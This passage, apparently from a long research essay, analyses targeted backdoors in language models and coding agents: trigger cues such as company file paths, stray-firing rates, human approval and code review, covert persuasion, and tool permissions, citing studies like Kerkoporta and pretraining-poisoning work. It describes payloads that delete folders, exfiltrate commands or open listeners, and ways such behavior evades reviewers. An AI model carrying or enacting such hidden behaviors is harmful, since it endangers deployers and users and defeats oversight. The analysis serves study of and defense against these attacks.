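The idea of aiming a hidden behavior at particular people predates chatbots. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied models that complete lines of code for programmers. They wanted the model to recommend an insecure option, but only in files belonging to a chosen developer, company or project. One such option was ECB, an outdated encryption method that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of encrypted text, revealing patterns in the original.

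To find cues that met both requirements, they first collected text from the top of the target's files, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or the name of an in-house module. For specificity, they discarded anything that also appeared in a random sample of other people's files. For prevalence, they picked a small set of cues from what was left so that most of the target's files contained at least one. One to three cues were enough for most of the projects they tried. For a coding-contest platform called vj4, the name of its own module was enough, since nearly every file imported it.

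In one test with a model based on GPT-2, the attack raised the chance that ECB was the top suggestion from 0 to 73 percent inside the targeted project, and the model almost never put it first elsewhere. An untargeted version reached 100 percent everywhere, so targeting made the attack less effective. Schuster and colleagues also trained the model to recommend the secure option when the cues were absent. In three case studies, this made it less likely to suggest the insecure option to other users than before the attack, so tests on unrelated code would have shown a slight improvement.

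These projects were public, so anyone could read their files. An attacker targeting a bank's private code would have to guess what its files have in common or obtain some first, much as Stuxnet's makers needed details of the plant they attacked.

The language a victim will write in is far easier to know in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, trained models to give abusive or wrong answers to anyone who wrote in a chosen language. Across 15 languages, the behavior worked more than 90 percent of the time in most cases on the task used for training, but it carried over poorly to other tasks. A model trained to misbehave in German on one set of common-sense questions did so in 98 percent of cases on that set, but in only 5 percent on a set about everyday physical situations. The average over six tasks was 37.61 percent, and a more elaborate training method improved on this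 by up to 37.35 percent. If the author of such a behavior doesn't know what the victims will use the model for, the trigger may be present in every prompt and still not work on their tasks.

Targeting by the language of a prompt, which Wang and colleagues describe as precise, is precise only if the target is everyone who speaks that language. Choosing German would cover tens of millions of people in several countries and miss an employee of a German firm who works in English. A rare language narrows the group, but it still picks out a population rather than an organization.

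A trigger can also depend on a user's views. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the hidden behavior favors a particular politician. When a user shows signs of extreme views that would benefit that politician if the user acted on them, the model encourages the user to act. The trigger does not require a name or fixed phrase, so it can respond to the same view expressed in many different ways. This suits someone who wants to target a certain kind of person rather than a specific individual.

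### A company's own file paths

An organization's name is a more selective cue than a language, and it often enters an agent's prompt without anyone deliberately typing it, because folder names on the organization's machines include it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared this kind of cue with a planted string. Their experiment is unusually complete because they trained every model from scratch and then put it through the later stages that turn a raw language model into an agent.

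The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent, or roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. The payload was a command to download a script from a fixed address and run it. The script's author could rewrite it later, so the payload's effect was not fixed. One set of poisoned documents tied the payload to file paths containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Another tied it to a row of ten unusual Japanese punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary writing.

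All later training was clean. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on conversations and command-line tasks, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. After each stage, Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests and counted a request as a success if at least one run produced the payload. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

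| Trigger and model size | After learning from web text | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Natural path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Natural path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Planted string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
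| Planted string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Planted string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The hidden behavior is weak at first because the raw model has not yet learned the format for agent requests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it that format, and the hidden behavior appears along with the useful ones. The two later stages barely weaken the hidden behavior. Success rises with model size for both triggers, but results for the middle size are noisy. Its three runs using the natural path had final rates between 24.4 and 83.5 percent.

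The form of the poisoned text mattered more than the trigger. These results come from documents that mention the rule in passing as a fact, such as a note about a software fix. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, the largest model ended at 3.2 percent with the natural path and 0.0 percent with the planted string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites an imitated reply but leaves in place a false belief that the agent later acts on.

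Thirty-two attempts is a generous allowance. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the payload 50.9 percent of the time with the natural path and 1.8 percent of the time with the planted string. If every attempt with the planted string had the same 1.8 percent chance, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44 percent of requests. They succeeded on only 10.5 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests. With the natural path, 32 attempts at 50.9 percent each should almost never all fail, yet about 7 percent of requests never produced the payload. Some wordings seem to suppress the behavior however many times the agent receives them, so a target that keeps sending similar requests may be safe by luck.

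The most useful result for an attacker is that the behavior did not depend on particular paths. The test requests used 982 invented paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned text. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model succeeded on 92.0 percent of them, compared with 92.2 percent of paths it had seen. Gauss's payload could stay locked because one folder had the wrong name, whereas an attacker using a trigger like this one needs to know only that the company's name will be somewhere in the path.

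Part of the gap between the triggers, 92.7 against 10.5 percent, could reflect the kind of request each appeared in. The natural paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step, and the example that Hu and colleagues print even asks for a remote setup script. The planted string appeared next to unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any request to download or install something.

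How narrowly the model responds to the natural path is also largely untested. No control used a setup request with another company's name in the path, so the model may have learned to respond to "anthropic" specifically, or to setup requests that mention any company's folder. Tests that removed the trigger from otherwise identical requests covered only the planted string, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06 percent of those samples. After the later training stages, the models never produced the payload on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests, whichever trigger they had, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to near misses.

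### Stray firings at scale

A low false activation rate can still produce many false activations if enough people use the model. Suppose 10,000 deployments each send it 1,000 prompts a day, 10 million in total, and almost none contain the trigger. At a false activation rate of 0.3 percent, the model would produce the payload about 30,000 times a day without the trigger. Keeping false activations below one a day would require a rate below 1 in 10 million.

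Tests of the usual size cannot establish a rate that low. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false activation in $n$ independent tests is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, comes from setting this to 5 percent:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the behavior never fires in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its stray firing rate is about 0.3 percent, the rate that gave 30,000 stray firings a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a single firing. A well-funded author could probably run that many on a small model, but the test prompts would also have to resemble what deployers type, which the author cannot see.

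The measured rates are well above what this imagined use would require. The 0.7 percent in *Sleeper Cell* would mean 70,000 stray firings a day before the trigger year. Longer triggers misfire less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the rate fell from about 1 percent with one trigger word to about 0.1 percent with five, which would still mean 10,000 stray firings a day. The 0.06 percent that Hu and colleagues measured for the planted string would mean 6,000. Stray firings would be more frequent among users whose prompts resemble the trigger.

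How much stray firings matter to the author depends on the payload. An unexplained command that copies credentials is conspicuous, and among thousands of cases a day somebody would probably find one in a log. A flaw in generated code is much less conspicuous, and an extra 0.3 percent would go unnoticed among the far more frequent flaws that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1's ordinary code. An author with a crude payload therefore needs far better specificity than one with a subtle payload, unless the author does not care about harming bystanders or being discovered early. The number of users matters too. If only 20 organizations run the model at the same rate, 0.3 percent comes to 60 stray firings a day.

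### When the cue and the target come apart

Even a model that never misfires has to rely on a cue that stands in for the target, and that cue can be missing from the target's prompts or appear in someone else's. The simplest way to miss a target is that its name never reaches the model. Some deployers replace names with placeholders before a prompt leaves their systems, and many employees have no reason to mention their employer when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. In these cases the name can't trigger the behavior, however well the author trained it.

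An author can instead choose cues that such a filter does not remove, such as file paths, in-house modules or the specialist vocabulary of the target's work. These are harder to remove because the agent often needs them to do its job. But they are also harder for an outsider to know, and nuclear engineering firms, for example, share much of their vocabulary, so it does little to tell one from another. A set of tools found only in one harness could also serve as a cue.

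The opposite error, mistaking an outsider for someone at the target company, is at least as likely. A company's name in a prompt shows that the prompt concerns the company, but not that someone there wrote it. A supplier drafting a contract, a journalist investigating the firm, a job applicant and a competitor's analyst all type the name. If the company is well known, outsiders may well write most of the prompts that name it. File paths are better evidence of who is using the model, since they usually come from the machine on which the agent is working. But software vendors also put their names in folders on their customers' machines, so a path containing a vendor's name can come from a customer's machine as well as from the vendor's own.

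Models can also respond to inputs other than the exact trigger they were trained on. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models to respond to the name James Bond and found that "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked, at lower but notable rates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words never used as triggers in training could bring out the planted behavior. Moving the trigger to a different position in the prompt made little difference. This imprecision helps prevalence, because a misspelled name still works, but hurts specificity, because similar names work too. It also gives defenders a chance of finding the behavior without guessing the exact trigger.

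A trigger stored outside the model's weights can require an exact phrase. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) hid the trigger in the chat template, a short program bundled with many downloadable models that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a phrase, ignoring capitalization, and adds hidden instructions only if it finds the phrase. "Jim Bond" would not set off a template that checks for "James Bond". A backdoor in the template is harder to conceal than one in the weights, because anyone who opens the template can read both the phrase and the instructions. And if the phrase is a company's name, a journalist who types it correctly will still set off the backdoor.

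### Combining cues

An author can reduce harm to bystanders by requiring several cues at once, such as a company's name in a file path, a certain programming library and a date after the start of 2027. The table continues the example of 10 million prompts a day, again with invented figures. Each cue appears in 1 percent of other people's prompts. For each cue, the author has an 80 percent chance of being right that the target uses it, and if so, it appears in 60 percent of the target's prompts. All the cues are independent.

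| Cues required | Bystander prompts per day with all cues | Share of target's prompts with all cues, if every guess is right | Chance that every guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 10 | 22% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 13% | 41% |

With four cues, bystanders would meet the full trigger only about once in ten days. The share of the target's prompts that meet it falls from 60 to 13 percent, but this hardly matters, since a target that sends 1,000 prompts a day would still meet the trigger about 130 times. The serious drawback, shown in the last column, is that each added cue might be wrong for the target. If the target does not use the library, or its harness never includes the date in the prompt, the behavior will not fire there.

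The cues would not be independent in practice either. A firm that uses an unusual library probably has suppliers and competitors who use it too, so bystanders would match the combination more often than the table shows. The calculation also assumes that the model acts only when all the cues are present, which models do not learn reliably.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trained models to show a hidden behavior only when two cue words appeared, one in the instruction and one in the text it applied to. With few poisoned examples, a model tended to show the behavior when only one of the words was present. In a test that asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to name the emotion in a message, poisoning 1 percent of the training data made the behavior appear in 81.5 percent of cases with both words and 32.9 percent with only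 the instruction word. At 3 percent poisoning, the figures were 96.2 and 3.4 percent.

In the imagined use above, about 99,000 bystander prompts a day would contain one particular cue without the other. At a rate of 3.4 percent, the hidden behavior would fire on about 3,400 of them, more than the 1,000 prompts that contain both cues. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the payload in Huang and colleagues' test was a wrong label that models sometimes give anyway. An unpoisoned LLaMA model gave it in 2 to 3 percent of the same kinds of cases.

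To teach the model to act only when every cue was present, Huang and colleagues added examples in which some cues were missing and the model behaved normally. With $n$ cues there are $2^n - 2$ such incomplete combinations, so five cues require 30 kinds of counterexample. With two cue words, the researchers also had to add examples with both words in the wrong parts of the prompt, because these had triggered the hidden behavior too. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in combining a code word with a minimum prompt length. The word was the stronger signal and could outweigh the length condition, so the researchers had to concentrate the training examples around the minimum length.

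Making the trigger too strict can weaken the attack. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned data for the model BLOOM-7B from 3 to 5 percent, false activations fell from about 2 to about 1 percent, but the attack's success rate when both cue words were present fell from 94.5 to 76.7 percent. They think the model had partly learned that the cue words meant it should not act. The problem went away with still more poisoned data. They also found that larger models needed more poisoned examples before the behavior became reliable, whereas Hu and colleagues found that a fixed share of poisoned text worked better in larger models. The two studies planted their behaviors at different stages of training and used different kinds of triggers, so it is unclear which pattern would hold for a combined trigger in a much larger model.

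An author can reach some targets that a single cue would miss by accepting any one of several cues, as Schuster and colleagues did to identify a project. If either of two libraries can trigger the behavior, and the author has an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each, the chance that the target uses at least one is 96 percent. The behavior also affects bystanders more often, because roughly twice as many of their prompts meet the condition.

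## Harm that a person must first accept

A model with no tools can only produce text, so a hidden behavior in it does no harm until somebody runs the code, follows the advice, relies on the analysis or believes the argument. Whoever planted the behavior therefore depends on a stranger who doesn't know they are helping.

Approval is a person's decision to let a model's output take effect. Sometimes the person examines the output first, as when a programmer reads generated code and tests it on edge cases before adopting it. At other times the person just clicks to let the work continue. A log may record both as the same approval, but only the examination is likely to stop a hidden behavior. Some deployers let agents act without approval, which removes this limit on what a hidden behavior can do.

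### From a planted flaw to a break-in

Suppose that, when a request names a certain bank, a compromised model writes a login page that accepts any password. Five steps must happen before the flaw lets an intruder in. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires and the model writes the flaw | 0.9 | 0.9 |
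| The developer accepts the code | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Testing and review miss the flaw | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| The code goes into use where outsiders can reach it | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Someone who knows of the flaw finds it there | 0.1 | 0.0054 |

About 1 in 185 triggered requests ends in a break-in. Nobody tells the author which firms adopted the code, so whoever exploits the flaw has to reach it from outside, like the holder of the secret behind Dual_EC_DRBG. Criminals who scan the internet for common mistakes might also find it, but that wouldn't necessarily help the author.

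These odds suit an author who wants many victims and doesn't care which. Across 100,000 triggered requests, the model would cause about 540 break-ins. If the author wants to break into one particular bank, and the bank's programmers make 20 such requests, the chance of at least one break-in is $1-(1-0.0054)^{20}$, or about 10 percent.

Even 10 percent is too high if the 20 requests share the same obstacles. If a bank keeps its new software on an internal network, an attacker can't reach any of the 20 pages, and an attacker who can't find one page probably can't find the others. If either all the pages are exposed or none are, and the attacker finds either all of them or none, the chance falls to about 3 percent, and more requests barely raise it. But someone who has picked a bank probably knows where its login page is. Raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the 3 percent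 to about 26 percent.

The steps can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Suppose half of all teams are careless, accepting flawed code 80 percent of the time and missing the flaw in review 70 percent of the time. The other half accept it 20 percent of the time and miss it 10 percent of the time. The averages are 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to 20 percent, but flawed code passes both steps 29 percent of the time, because the teams that accept more of it also miss more flaws in review. Researchers usually measure these steps separately, in different groups of people, so multiplying their results can understate the risk.

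### What developers accept

The BadSeek demonstration shows how easily someone can arrange the first step. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes how BadSeek's developer altered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model so that it added a malicious element to web pages. The alteration took half an hour on one graphics processor, and the model otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original.

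BadSeek's developer also answers the objection that code review would catch such an element. A programmer may run the code before anyone reviews it, and a flaw can be as small as one wrong character in the name of a software package. The first point is stronger, because code that does its damage as soon as someone runs it skips the last three steps in the table, which raises the chance of harm from 0.0054 to 0.45. The faulty login page can't skip those steps, because it is harmless until an intruder uses it. The demonstration had no test users, so it provides no evidence about how often people accept such code.

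The most direct evidence on whether people accept harmful suggestions from a model is a fairly old experiment. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three short programming tasks. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks, and didn't tell the participants.

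The table shows how many participants in each group wrote insecure code. The figures in brackets are the share who did so by accepting the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
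| System command open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the code-writing tool mostly skimmed its suggestions and checked that the program worked. Those with the completion tool often began with examples from the web, so the tool had fewer chances to make suggestions. Security specialists did no better overall than the other developers. Most of them knew about the kinds of flaw involved but said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

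The database task shows that an insecure program is not always the result of the planted suggestion. Nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same mistake, so the suggestion made no difference to the number of insecure programs. It apparently made a large difference with the weak encryption method.

Each group had only ten participants. The tasks weren't part of anyone's real job, so the participants may have taken less care than usual. The experiment ended when they submitted their code, so it measured acceptance but not what later testing or a second reviewer would have caught.

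Newer studies of unpoisoned assistants suggest that developers still often miss flaws. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two of 14 participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote fully secure code, with or without an assistant, yet most were confident that they had. A planted flaw could easily go unnoticed among so many accidental ones. But an attacker gains less by planting flaws that developers would introduce without an assistant.

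### How closely people look before they click

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all requests. 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

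A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

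The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But the commands were meant to be obvious, and someone hiding a behavior would presumably choose less conspicuous ones.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste or cost, but people seem to pay more attention when a decision comes up less often and is easier to understand.

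Many permission requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short command can run a long script, so a user may read the whole request and still not know what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, so it isn't good evidence that users have come to trust the agent.

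Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the rest, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training programmers to read code carefully may therefore give a company little protection against a bad command.

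### Checks that do not tire

These results support the objection that approval is a formality. In the invented chain, if developers accepted every flaw, the chance of a break-in would double, to about 1 in 93. If testing and review also missed every flaw, it would be 1 in 37. The remaining protection would come mainly from the chance that nobody exposes the flawed code to outsiders, or that nobody finds the flaw. That protects a single intended victim reasonably well, but it does little to stop an attacker who can try thousands of firms.

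The usual reply is that automated tests, second reviewers and separate security tools don't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. AI code reviewers also seem to have improved. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed critical flaws. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI reviewers on 1,088 flaws planted by AI attackers, and the reviewers caught 85 to 91 percent. The two studies used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable.

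Multiplying reviewers' miss rates overstates how much adding reviewers helps. If the three reviewers had missed flaws independently, only one or two of the 1,088 flaws would have got past all of them, but 28 did. A second reviewer is still worth having, because the best of the three caught 69 percent of the flaws that the weakest one missed. In the invented chain, a reviewer that caught 69 percent of the remaining flaws would reduce the chance of a break-in from 1 in 185 to about 1 in 600.

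Tests find only what somebody thought to test. The faulty login page passes a test that enters the right password but fails one that enters a wrong password. Security scanners look for known mistakes without a specific request, but they make many errors. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared scanner reports with a manual review of 1,080 pieces of generated code. Only 65 percent of one popular scanner's reports and 61 percent of another's matched the manual review. A scanner can also miss the same flaw every time, and an attacker can check a planted flaw against public scanners before releasing the model.

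If a deployer asks the compromised model to review code that it wrote, the request may include the same bank name or file path that triggered the flaw, and the model may not report what it planted. A model from a different developer is a better reviewer, though it may miss some of the same flaws.

Many teams don't use these checks. When Wu and colleagues asked how developers review generated code, 38 percent said they relied on automated tests, 21 percent on another developer and 12 percent on another AI tool. In open projects, developers and agents usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can inspect before adding them to the shared code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests have no record of human review.

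*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports similar results. In its comparison, about 71 percent of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but most of those were reviewed only by other agents. Its figures imply that a person left a review on roughly 30 percent of all the agents' pull requests. People can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that a person read is probably higher. Even so, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found that projects accepted many flawed contributions.

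The objection is therefore largely right about approval that takes only a click, but wrong about approval that depends on several independent checks. A deployer's protection depends mostly on whether it has set up those checks, and much less on whether a person has to click to approve.

### Advice and persuasion

Advice is harder to test than code. BadSeek's developer also described a version that sorts email and labels any message from a chosen sender as safe. An employee who relied on that label might open a fraudulent message. A false figure in a financial analysis could do similar damage. The reader's main protection is a second source, such as another filter or an independent calculation, but people often ask a model because they don't have one.

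People can also trust a model more after it has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could change beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, but someone has to notice the error first.

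Open persuasion can also change what people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. In all these experiments, however, the researchers arranged a conversation on the subject, whereas a hidden behavior has to start from whatever the user is discussing.

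*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this in ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they assigned some voters to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

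Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was statistically detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

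One reason was lack of opportunity. The chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's, so a passing mention seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. People with more openings for the subject were also no more persuaded.

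Users with the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Making the hidden persuasion stronger or more frequent would therefore probably make it easier to detect. As with planted flaws, the method works better at scale. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election if it reached enough voters, but it would be nearly useless against one particular official. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence so far of AI persuasion working in the real world, despite the strong results in studies.

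The experiment has limits as evidence about hidden behaviors. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot written instructions instead of training the behavior into its weights, and they note that training can make a model more persuasive. They studied one policy on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The experiment also did not test false answers to practical questions, such as which supplier to choose, where the user has asked for a recommendation and may act on it the same day.

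It also didn't test a model that behaves normally until a user raises the chosen subject, then argues openly and at length. Such a conversation might have an effect closer to 21 points than to 1, but the author would still have to wait for a user to start it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of US conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 1 in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

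## Harm done through tools the deployer has granted

Many agents act without waiting for anyone's approval. A hidden behavior can make such an agent delete files or send out data without a person's help, so the potential harm depends largely on the permissions the deployer has granted.

### How a request becomes an action

A model uses a tool by writing a request with the tool's name and inputs. A request to read a file, for example, includes the file's location. The harness checks the request's format and applies its own permission rules before carrying it out.

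An agent's operations usually run under the account of the person who started it, so the agent can delete a project folder or open the payroll database only if that person could. A hidden behavior has only these permissions, because a weights file has no privileges of its own on the machine that runs it. But the harness can't distinguish a request produced by the hidden behavior from a useful one, since both arrive in the same format.

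In Claude Code, a deployer can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require the user's approval. Claude Code checks the denials first, so a broad denial overrides any narrower permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A hidden behavior that changes the model's requests therefore can't change what the rules permit, unless the agent can edit them.

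### BadAgent and Kerkoporta

Early experiments on backdoored agents used models that wrote their actions as plain text for other software to interpret. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run shell commands, browse websites or shop online, and to misuse those abilities when a trigger appeared. The models did so in 85 to 100 percent of triggered tests and never without the trigger. After further training on clean data, the attack's success rate was still 90 percent or more.

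Newer agents make structured requests, reason at length before acting and work through many steps. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hidden behavior still works under those conditions. It assumes that an author fine-tunes an open-weight model, offers it for download and then "relinquishes all control once the model is published". The author can study the popular harnesses before publishing, because anyone can connect one to their own model and read everything it sends.

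The researchers used versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and three coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi. They trained separate models for three payloads:

- Deleting the agent's working folder, an attack on availability (whether the owner can use the data).
- Changing a shell start-up file so that the machine sends every later command to the attacker, an attack on confidentiality.
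- Opening a listener through which the attacker can connect to the machine and control it, which the researchers class as an attack on integrity.

Only the deletion is complete as soon as the agent acts. The other two help the author only if the machine can reach the author's server, or the author can find and reach the machine. Both are attempts to regain the contact that the author gave up at publication.

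The trigger was a made-up keyword in a file's name or contents, which the agent came across during ordinary work such as summarizing a project. The researchers added the keyword just before each run. An author without access to the target's files could not do this.

To teach the behavior, they added 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples to about 2,400 recordings of solved coding tasks. They paired each poisoned example with a clean counterpart, then used a short round of reinforcement learning to restore lost coding skill. Familiar tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. Unfamiliar ones used five public code projects, with 20 triggered and 20 clean runs on each. These are the success rates in Claude Code with 1,200 poisoned examples, before the reinforcement learning:

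| Payload | 4 billion, familiar | 4 billion, unfamiliar | 9 billion, familiar | 9 billion, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 95.3% | 84.4% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Report later commands | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Open a listener | 93.7% | 89.7% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

With 600 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 86 to 100 percent of the time on familiar tasks but only 33 to 63 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. With 240 or fewer, the command-reporting payload never worked on an unfamiliar task. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore greatly overestimate how often the attack works.

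The rates for unfamiliar tasks count only the runs in which the agent came across the keyword. In the best case, 94.8 percent, the agent found the keyword in 90 of 100 runs, and the payload took effect on the test machine in 85. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, counted a success whenever the command appeared in the model's output, and had a language model judge whether such commands would work. The two measures differ little in Kerkoporta, where nearly every payload the model requested also took effect. They would differ much more in a harness that refused the requests. Syros and colleagues left human intervention out of their study, so their results apply to agents that already have enough authority to act without it.

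False activations were rare. Five of the six combinations in the table had none in 100 clean runs, though with that few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model with the listener, the payload activated in 5 of 20 clean runs on one project.

#### A clue in the reasoning

The training taught both models to mention the trigger and payload in their written reasoning before acting. Without those mentions in the poisoned examples, success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 94.8 to 1.0 percent in the smaller model and from 84.1 percent to zero in the larger one. The version without the mentions closely follows BadAgent's method, so BadAgent's high success rates don't carry over to these reasoning models.

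Defenders can check the agent's reasoning, which shows what it is about to do even though its final reply mentions only the task. The reasoning may not remain a reliable clue, though. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless.

Slower work is another possible sign. After the repair training, the larger model still scored below its clean original on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software fixes, at 47.3 against 54.3 percent, largely because more of its runs hit the time limit. The smaller model scored slightly below its original on the same test but beat it on a benchmark of terminal tasks, 35.6 to 31.0 percent. Only that last result fits the researchers' suggestion that a poisoned model could attract users by performing better than the original.

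#### Changing the harness

Whoever plants the hidden behavior doesn't know which harness a deployer will use, so the researchers ran models trained on recordings from Claude Code in the other two harnesses. They also trained a version to act only if the keyword appeared and the harness offered a certain tool found in Claude Code.

| Version and setting | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| General version in Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
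| General version in Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| General version in Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |
| Bound version in Claude Code, tool present | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Bound version in Claude Code, tool absent | 0% | 0% |
| Bound version in Pi | 0% | 0% |

Codex probably caused the largest drop because it expects shell commands in a different form. The averages also don't show that some failures were complete. On one project, the smaller model succeeded in every run in Claude Code and in none in Pi or Codex. A fixed payload can therefore fail simply because of which software the target uses.

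Binding the trigger to a harness lets the author select a group of users, but makes the behavior less reliable in the smaller model. It also makes testing harder, because a deployer who tests a model in Pi and then runs it in Claude Code could miss the behavior even if the test included the keyword. Removing unused tools could disable a bound trigger by accident. It would also reduce the agent's authority, so it is worthwhile even if no tool is part of a trigger.

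### Destruction needs less than theft

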